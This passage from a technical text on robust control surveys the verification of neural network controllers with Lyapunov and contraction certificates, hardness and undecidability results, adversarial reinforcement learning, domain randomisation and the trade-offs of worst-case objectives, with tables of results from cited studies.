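Neural network verifiers work on one box of states at a time. The verifier computes guaranteed bounds on the output of every neuron and carries them through the controller, the plant's equations and the Lyapunov function $V$. If the upper bound on the change in $V$ is negative, $V$ decreases throughout the box. Otherwise, the verifier splits the box and checks each part.

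Suppose a ReLU's input $z$ lies between $-1$ and 2. The verifier can bound its output from above by the line $\tfrac23(z+1)$, which allows an output of about 0.67 at $z=0$, where the true output is 0. If the verifier splits the range at $z=0$, it can describe the ReLU exactly on each side. The errors therefore disappear as the verifier divides the state space into smaller boxes, but halving a box along each of $n$ state variables produces $2^n$ boxes.

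A separate problem arises near the target, where $V$ and its rate of decrease both approach zero, so even a tiny error in the limits invalidates the proof. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, leave out a small neighbourhood of the target and note that they therefore do not prove convergence to the target itself. Their networks are positive away from the target by construction, so they only have to verify the decrease. *Hyperlyve* (2026) splits a ReLU network into the regions where it is linear and proves full convergence for the plant's exact equations. It also notes that a complete search by splitting often takes too long in higher dimensions.

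### Training the controller and the certificate together

A certificate found after training may cover only a small region, because the training never aimed for one. Several groups therefore train the controller and the certificate at the same time. The details vary, but the procedure usually resembles this:

1. Start from a rough controller, often a linear one.
2. Search for states where the certificate's inequality fails, by following its gradient.
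3. Adjust both networks to remove these failures.
4. When the search finds no more, run a verifier over the whole region. If it fails, train further or shrink the region.

The table shows what this achieved in three studies.

| Study | System | State variables | Uncertainty | Proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junnarkar and colleagues | Pendulum | 4, including 2 in the controller | Disturbance torque | Gain bound, no escape | 32 minutes |
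| Junnarkar and colleagues | Pendulum | 4, including 2 in the controller | Motor error up to 25% | Stability | 115 minutes |
| Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) | Pendulum | 2 | None | Convergence | 4 seconds |
| Li and colleagues | Cart-pole | 4 | None | Convergence | 21 hours |
| Li and colleagues | Planar quadrotor | 6 | None | No escape from a set | 58 hours |
| Li and colleagues | Quadrotor | 12 | None | Nothing | n/a |
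| Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) | Quadrotor | 10 | None | Contraction | 11 minutes |

The times for Li and colleagues cover only verification, while the others include training. "Convergence" and "stability" again exclude a small neighbourhood of the target.

Junnarkar and colleagues' motor can deliver only 2 per cent more torque than it needs to hold the pendulum horizontal. Training the storage function increased the certified area for the gain bound from 8.2 to 10.8, and training the controller too increased it to 12.5. For the uncertain motor, the area grew from 6.0 to 8.1. These gains are small compared with the 51-fold gain from dropping the quadratic constraints on known functions. A gradient search found violations beyond an area of 13.1, so the verifier can have missed little of the area where the bound holds.

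The gain bound is weak because it only requires a gain of at most 100. The disturbance torque could reach 0.075 newton-metres, and a constant disturbance of that size could cause a typical deviation of up to 7.5, measured in radians and radians per second, which is more than a full turn. The proof that the state never leaves the certified region is more useful.

In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li and colleagues focused on enlarging the region of attraction. For the cart-pole, this region fills less than 1 per cent of the training domain, so random samples rarely land inside it. The team mixed states from inside and outside the current estimate of the region, and expanded the domain whenever simulated trajectories returned from further away. The final region for the cart-pole was about 330 times larger than the best earlier one.

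Verification scaled poorly with the number of state variables, taking seconds with two and almost a day with four. For the planar quadrotor, the researchers could prove only that trajectories cannot leave a certain set, not that they converge. For the 12-state quadrotor, more than a million simulated trajectories from the estimated region all converged, but a gradient search could still find states where $V$ fails to decrease. The controller may still work well there, but this $V$ does not prove that it does.

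### The largest system with a proof

The ten-state quadrotor is the largest jointly trained system in the table with a proof over a whole region. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli and colleagues prove contraction, meaning that neighbouring trajectories move closer together. They train a second network that defines the distance between states. Along each axis, the region covers positions within 10 metres of the centre and speeds up to 5 metres per second. It also covers tilts up to 22.5 degrees.

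The proof has to show that a matrix with 100 entries, each known only to lie in an interval, has the right sign for every state in the region. Checking every combination of extreme values would take more than $10^{30}$ calculations, but a theorem from the 1990s reduces these to $2^{10}=1{,}024$. The form of the matrix also matters, because interval arithmetic treats each appearance of a quantity as if it could take a different value. For $x$ between 0 and 1, it gives $x-x$ a range of $-1$ to 1. In a one-state example, the usual formula gave an upper limit of 1.5 and the paper's rearrangement gave 0, which is just low enough for the proof.

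This still does not prove stability from every state in the region. Trajectories can leave the region, and some did in simulation, although the controller brought them back. The guarantee applies only to drones that start close enough to a planned trajectory well inside the region. For a drone hovering at the centre, Harapanahalli and colleagues' simple estimate of how close is a combined deviation of about 0.056 across all ten variables, such as 5.6 centimetres of position alone or 3.2 degrees of tilt alone. The true limit may be much larger, but it is difficult to find. The proof also assumes unlimited inputs and no disturbances.

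Other sources give different figures for the size of system that can be verified. *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) credits earlier methods with exact verification of systems with six to twelve states, but Li and colleagues write that no earlier method had produced any estimate of the region of attraction for their 12-state quadrotor. The counts also depend on which equations the proof covers. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* replaces the planar quadrotor's equations with a small network trained to imitate them. A proof for that network does not cover the original equations unless someone also bounds the difference between the two. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), verifying that the Lyapunov function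 decreases took between five minutes and two hours for a planar quadrotor, depending on the settings, and at least five hours for a robot arm.

### Hard and undecidable problems

Better software will not remove all of these difficulties. Ahmadi, Majumdar and Tedrake proved in *Complexity of Ten Decision Problems in Continuous Time Dynamical Systems* (2012) that many basic questions are NP-hard for plants with cubic polynomial equations. These include whether all trajectories from a given ball converge, whether a quadratic Lyapunov function exists near the target, and whether any controller of a given type can stabilise the plant.

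One of their proofs takes only a few lines. Let $p$ be a polynomial in which every term has degree four, and consider the plant $\dot x=-\nabla p(x)$, which has degree three. The squared distance from the target changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|x\|^2=-2\,x^{\mathsf T}\nabla p(x)=-8\,p(x).$$

Trajectories therefore stay inside the unit ball if and only if $p$ is never negative, and deciding that is NP-hard. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-size convex method can answer such questions exactly for every plant.

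With a network in the loop, even linear plants become difficult. Detailleur and colleagues cite earlier work showing that stability is NP-hard to decide in general with a single neuron. Korda proved that for ReLU controllers of any size, global stability is undecidable. The proof starts from systems of the form $x^+=\mathrm{sat}(Dx)$, which clip every entry of $Dx$ to lie between $-1$ and 1, and whose stability was already known to be undecidable. Three terms are enough to build the clipping from ReLUs:

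$$\mathrm{sat}(x)=\max(0,x+1)-\max(0,x-1)-1.$$

It follows that no formula can tell us in advance how high a polynomial degree we need before a failed search proves instability.

These results do not rule out a proof for a particular robot. As with $\mu$, they concern the hardest problems in a family, and a valid certificate for one robot is a proof however hard the family is. They also do not predict how long it would take to find a certificate for, say, a quadrotor with twelve state variables. The undecidability result is even further from practice, because it concerns convergence from every possible state, however distant, and allows no error in the answer.

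An engineer usually doesn't need an exact answer over unbounded states and time. In *Revisiting the Complexity of Stability of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, Gao, Kong and Clarke (2018) limit the states and the time to bounded ranges and fix a small tolerance $\delta$. The algorithm must report either that the system is stable or that a numerical change of at most $\delta$ would make it unstable, and it may give either answer if both are true. They proved this version decidable for a very wide range of nonlinear plants, while the unbounded version remains undecidable even with the tolerance. The tolerance matters little in practice, since nobody would want to rely on a robot that such a small change could destabilise. For one common form of stability, they also showed that the memory required grows only polynomially if the plant's equations are easy to compute. The computing time may still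 grow exponentially, so the algorithm could be far too slow for a robot with many state variables.

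## Training against an adversary in simulated driving and robotics

A certificate covers every state in a region, but proving one for a plant with six state variables can take days. For larger nonlinear tasks, many researchers keep the max-min objective but don't compute the minimum exactly. Leurent, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Approximate Robust Control of Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, write that robust control is "mainly restricted" to linear systems with bounded uncertainty, and that existing nonlinear methods suit plants of a special form and rather low dimension. They wanted to plan for a car in traffic, which is a large nonlinear system.

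### Two planners for a roundabout

A simulated car approaches a roundabout. It can speed up, slow down, change lanes left or right, or carry on, and it earns a reward for driving fast along its route without colliding. The other drivers respond to it, but the planner does not know exactly how they will behave.

The first planner uses a finite list of models, such as one for each combination of exits the other drivers might take. It simulates sequences of actions under every model and scores each sequence by the lowest total reward it gets under any model. Each reward is at most 1, so with discount factor $\gamma$, extending a sequence of $d$ actions can add at most $\gamma^d/(1-\gamma)$. The planner adds this amount to each score and extends the sequence with the highest result, which lets it skip most of the nearly ten million possible sequences of ten actions. A driver's exit affects many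 later states at once, so the list is not rectangular and the planner has to compare whole sequences.

For example, suppose the driver ahead may leave the roundabout or stay in it. Speeding up and then moving left earns 10 if the driver leaves and 0 otherwise, while speeding up and then moving right earns the reverse. Slowing down earns 6 in both cases. Neither sequence that begins with speeding up guarantees more than 0, so slowing down is the robust choice. Picking the best continuation under each model separately would make speeding up seem to guarantee 10. The planner is pessimistic in one respect, because it ignores what the car might observe before it has to choose a lane.

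The second planner handles continuous ranges, such as how much distance other drivers keep. For each candidate policy, it computes a box for each moment containing every state the traffic could reach, then adds up the lowest reward in each box. The total is a lower bound on the policy's worst-case return over the whole range. The first planner gives no such bound for a continuous range, because a real driver may not match any model on its list.

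The bound can be loose, partly because the boxes include unreachable states and partly because the worst states at different moments may require different parameter values. For example, a car with a constant speed between 8 and 12 metres per second may have travelled 8 metres after one second or 24 metres after two. No single speed gives both distances, but the planner may count a collision for each.

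| Unknown | Planner | Worst return | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other drivers' exits | One model, picked at random | 2.09 | 8.85 |
| Other drivers' exits | Robust, finite list | 8.99 | 10.78 |
| Other drivers' behaviour | One model, picked at random | 1.99 | 9.95 |
| Other drivers' behaviour | Robust, boxes | 7.88 | 10.73 |
| Nothing | True model | 9.83 | 10.84 |

The robust planners did far better than the baseline in the worst case and also better on average. But the baseline was weak because it relied on one randomly chosen model. A planner that averaged over all the models would be a harder test. The worst returns also come from 100 random episodes, and the simulated drivers always belonged to the uncertainty set.

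Leurent, Efimov and Maillard (2020), in *Robust-Adaptive Control of Linear Systems*, developed the second planner for linear plants with unknown coefficients, which it estimates from data as it goes. If the boxes contain no collision, the real plant will not collide either, with the same confidence as the estimate. Keeping the boxes small takes some care. Consider

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-\theta x+w,\qquad 1\le\theta\le2,\quad |w|\le0.05.$$

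Starting from zero, $x$ can never go beyond 0.05. A simple interval calculation bounds each end of the box using the opposite end. A box from $-r$ to $r$ then grows at the rate $2r+0.05$, which is more than sevenfold every second, even though every plant in the set is stable. Leurent and colleagues use a better calculation in which $r$ changes at the rate $-0.5r+0.05$ and settles at 0.1, twice the true limit.

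### Learning the disturbance

These planners run many simulations before each decision. Reinforcement learning runs most of its simulations in advance and uses them to adjust a policy. Morimoto and Doya (2000), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, added an adversary that learns alongside the policy. They took the game from H-infinity control, including its penalty on large disturbances. In the linear case, the learned policy and value function matched those from H-infinity theory. In a pendulum swing-up task, the policy still worked after changes in weight and friction that made ordinary reinforcement learning fail.

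In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to control simulated walking, hopping and swimming robots while an adversary pushed the robots at chosen points, such as a hopper's foot, with limited force. Training alternated between two phases, first improving the controller with the adversary fixed, then improving the adversary with the controller fixed.

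"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" argues that no one can list every difference between a simulator and the real world, but that many of the differences act like extra forces. High friction, for example, resembles a force against the motion. The argument holds only if the adversary is strong enough to produce these forces. An extra kilogram adds 9.8 newtons of weight, which an adversary limited to 5 newtons cannot imitate. But an adversary that is too strong always prevents the controller from completing its task, so the controller learns nothing.

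Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points. On four tasks, adversarial training gave higher average rewards than ordinary training, even without disturbances. The adversarially trained policies also performed better under most changes in mass and friction. The tests compared adversarial training only with ordinary training, so they do not show whether varying mass and friction during training would have worked as well.

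### What a trained adversary can prove

As in the pursuit game with a learned evader, the controller's score against a trained adversary is only an upper bound on the score it can guarantee, because a better adversary might lower the score further.

The robust value of the whole problem is harder to locate, because the controller may not be the best one either. Let $\hat K$ be the trained controller and $\hat\delta$ the trained adversary. Then

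$$\min_{\delta}J(\hat K,\delta)\;\le\;\max_K\min_{\delta}J(K,\delta)\;\le\;\max_K J(K,\hat\delta).$$

Training gives us $J(\hat K,\hat\delta)$, which lies between the two outer values but may be above or below the robust value in the middle. To get a true lower bound, we would need the exact worst case for $\hat K$, which these methods avoid computing.

### How alternating updates fail

Alternating training may also never settle. If a robot learns to brace against pushes from the left, the adversary learns to push from the right. The robot then learns to brace against those, and the adversary switches back.

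Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, found a more serious problem in linear plants with quadratic cost, where we can check every step by hand. One of their examples has a single state variable. If the control is $u=kx$ and the disturbance is $w=lx$, the state changes by

$$x^+=(2.7-0.45\,k+0.15\,l)\,x.$$

The controller minimises the sum of $x^2+u^2-2.07\,w^2$ over all steps, and the adversary maximises it. The solution of the game is $k=5.50$ and $l=0.88$. With these values, the state shrinks to 0.36 times its previous value at each step.

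Suppose training starts instead at $k=4.6$ with no disturbance. The multiplier is 0.63, so the loop is stable. The adversary then improves $l$ while $k$ stays fixed. At $l=2.47$ the multiplier reaches 1 and the state stops decaying, but each step still adds $9.5\,x^2$ to the cost. The total cost grows without limit as $l$ approaches 2.47, and the adversary's updates push the loop into instability. Without an adversary, the loop is stable for any $k$ between 3.78 and 8.22. But the adversary has a finite best reply only if $k$ is between about 4.95 and 6.66, where the H-infinity norm is below the level set by the penalty on disturbances.

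Training can also fail from a starting point inside that range. At $k=6.6$ the adversary's best reply is $l=-2.56$. If we fix the adversary there and improve the controller, the cost of each step is $(k^2-12.6)\,x^2$, which is negative for small $k$ because the penalty on the adversary's disturbance is subtracted from the cost. The controller can lower the total cost without limit by reducing $k$ towards 2.92, where the state again stops dying out. In effect, the controller benefits from destabilizing the plant, because the fixed adversary's penalty grows with the state.

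Zhang and colleagues proved that a different schedule works, in which the controller takes one small step at a time and the adversary finds its best reply after each step. If a best reply exists for the first controller, one exists for every later controller, and the method converges to the solution of the game. An engineer can find a suitable first controller by taking any stabilising controller and reducing its H-infinity norm. In simulations, simpler schedules usually, but not always, worked from such a start too. The proof depends on the linear-quadratic setting, where any point at which both players' gradients are zero solves the game. This does not hold in general for neural network policies that control a walking robot.

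### Weakening the adversary

When a plant is hard to stabilise, an adversary can learn to disturb it more easily than a controller can learn to control it. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) warn in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that an overly strong adversary can make the final policy less robust. Researchers have therefore tried several ways to restrain the adversary.

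Action-robust methods let the adversary act only through the robot's own motors. In one version, the adversary's action replaces the controller's with a small probability, such as 10 per cent. In another, the motors receive a command weighted 90 per cent to the controller and 10 per cent to the adversary. These methods suit uncertain actuators better than wind or a heavy load.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, reduce the adversary's reward when the robot is already close to falling. Otherwise, much of the training data comes from a robot on the ground, and the controller learns little about walking from it. On a simulated walker, returns were higher and steadier when the adversary attacked less in risky states than when it attacked more.

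In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) reward the adversary for the ratio of the controller's cost to the squared size of the disturbance. Doubling the disturbance quadruples the denominator, so it raises the adversary's reward only if the controller's cost more than quadruples. The ratio resembles the square of the gain in H-infinity control, but Lee and Lee stress that it doesn't provide the same worst-case guarantee, because it describes one trained adversary rather than the worst possible one.

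All these changes make training more stable, but they also move the adversary further from the worst case.

### Randomising the simulator

In domain randomisation, the simulator draws masses, friction and other quantities at random for each run, instead of having an adversary choose them, and the policy learns to do well on average. *KiRAS* (2026), a method for training four-legged robots, varies the friction coefficient from 0.5 to 1.25, delays commands by up to 15 milliseconds, and gives the robot a small push every five seconds.

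A high average score can hide rare failures. Suppose one policy scores 100 for 98 per cent of the permitted masses and 0 for the rest, while another always scores 95. Training on randomly chosen masses favours the first policy because its average is 98, even though its worst-case score is 0. Randomising over a wider range covers more conditions but makes the task harder to learn. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) finds that the best width depends on both the task and the algorithm.

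Randomisation can be enough for demanding tasks on real robots. In *Teaching a Robot Dog New Tricks* (2026), a Unitree B1 trained with random sensor noise, delays and forces opened doors, crawled through tight spaces and dug up the ground. It used no cameras, and its policy ran on a Raspberry Pi. However, these demonstrations did not compare randomisation with adversarial training.

### Adversary or randomisation

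Lee and Lee compared the two approaches on simulated pendulums mounted on carts, with 20 training runs for each. The table shows the average cost for a single pendulum, where lower is better.

| Training | Unchanged plant | Sideways force of 6 | Hardest change of mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 28.8 | 19.4 |
| Random masses | 0.78 | 53.6 | 11.8 |
| Random forces | 1.45 | 41.0 | 39.2 |
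| Adversary, as in Pinto and colleagues | 0.59 | 28.5 | 21.9 |
| Adversary with the ratio objective | 1.91 | 34.1 | 16.7 |
| Adversary replaces 10% of actions | 4.24 | 43.3 | 20.3 |
| Adversary mixed into every action | 8.17 | 34.7 | 28.7 |

Randomising the masses gave the best result when the mass changed and the worst under a force. Under a force, training against the standard adversary worked better than randomisation but hardly better than ordinary training, so the adversary explains little of the difference.

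The ratio objective helped a great deal on a double pendulum, which is much harder to balance. Under a force of 4, the pendulum fell in 8 per cent of runs, compared with at least 54 per cent for controllers trained ordinarily, with random masses or against the other adversaries. But when the masses changed, the objective's average advantage over training with random forces was no larger than the variation between training runs. None of these tests measures the worst case, because they used constant forces and fixed masses instead of an adversary.

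*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), published in October, is a much broader benchmark. Its main comparison covers 20 algorithms and 220 altered conditions in simulated walking, manipulation, navigation and driving. In the walking tasks, gravity, body shape and motor strength differ from normal by up to 40 per cent. Scores are scaled so that 0 is usually a random policy's performance and 100 an expert's. Robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than ordinary ones under the smallest changes and 5.1 points higher under the largest. Both groups did worse as the changes grew.

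In more detailed tests on a hopping robot, a randomised policy did best under altered dynamics and delays, while a policy trained against an adversary that falsifies sensor readings did best under sensor noise and disturbed actions.

This comparison of the two ideas is not quite fair, because the randomised policy used a base algorithm that generally does better on walking tasks, while the other policy had five times as many training steps. Chen and colleagues also compared each method with its own base algorithm. Methods that perturb the simulated world, by randomisation or adversarial forces, gained 6.6 points, while those that change how the policy learns, mostly with adversarial sensor errors, gained 5.5. The margins of error overlap.

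Methods that learn only from recorded data gained less, possibly because the data doesn't contain the conditions that matter. One such method is a version of robust value iteration for continuous states, which trains a network on worst-case Bellman updates.

When several changes were combined, even the best policies fell below half of their normal scores on the hopper and on an arm that pushes an object. In another test, a simulated arm had to open a drawer without straining its joints. A randomised policy opened it in 99.6 per cent of episodes but exceeded the cost budget for joint limits every time. A method that combines randomisation with an explicit safety cost opened it equally often and stayed within the budget in 84 per cent of episodes.

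### Whether to aim for the worst case

Critics of the worst-case objective usually say that it makes controllers too cautious. A car that allows for every possible move by other drivers might never enter a roundabout. For linear plants, we can calculate how much performance this caution loses. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) combines random noise with an adversary on a limited budget, and a budget of zero gives the LQR. The one-state game from the chapter on H-infinity control has the same trade-off. The table shows how each controller performs under random noise of unit intensity and under the worst possible disturbance.

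| Design level $\gamma$ | Average cost under noise | Worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 2.41 | 1.85 |
| 2 | 2.53 | 1.55 |
| 1.5 | 2.85 | 1.37 |
| 1.1 | 6.59 | 1.09 |

Designing for $\gamma=2$ lowers the worst-case gain by 16 per cent and raises the average cost by only 5 per cent. Lowering $\gamma$ to 1.1 nearly triples the average cost. In this example, the degree of caution matters more than whether to use any.

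The result also depends on the uncertainty set. If the set is too large, the adversary will use its least plausible member, and if it is too small, the guarantee will not cover the failure that happens. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a robot policy that follows camera images kept 95 per cent of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity but only 33 per cent when the images were blurred. An uncertainty set containing only physical parameters would have missed the policy's main weakness. Randomisation has the same problem, because someone still has to choose the ranges.

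The worst-case objective makes most sense when a failure is serious and cannot be undone. At the roundabout, when the other drivers' behaviour was unknown, the ordinary planner's mean return was 7 per cent below the robust planner's, but its worst return was about a quarter of the robust planner's worst. An engineer who compared only the averages would see little reason to prefer the robust planner.

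A middle course is to maximise the average score over the worst few per cent of cases. Over the worst 5 per cent, the policy that scores either 100 or 0 averages 60 and the policy that always scores 95 averages 95, so this objective favours the reliable one. Pinto and colleagues give this objective as their formal aim and use the adversary to find the bad cases. Unlike a pure worst-case objective, this one requires a probability for each case.

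Engineers who train a controller by randomisation can still use an adversary to test it. They fix the finished controller and train a new adversary against it, as Pinto and colleagues did in one of their tests. The controller no longer adapts, so the adversary trains against a fixed target. Like the optimisation searches used to clear flight controllers, this test can find failures but cannot rule them out.
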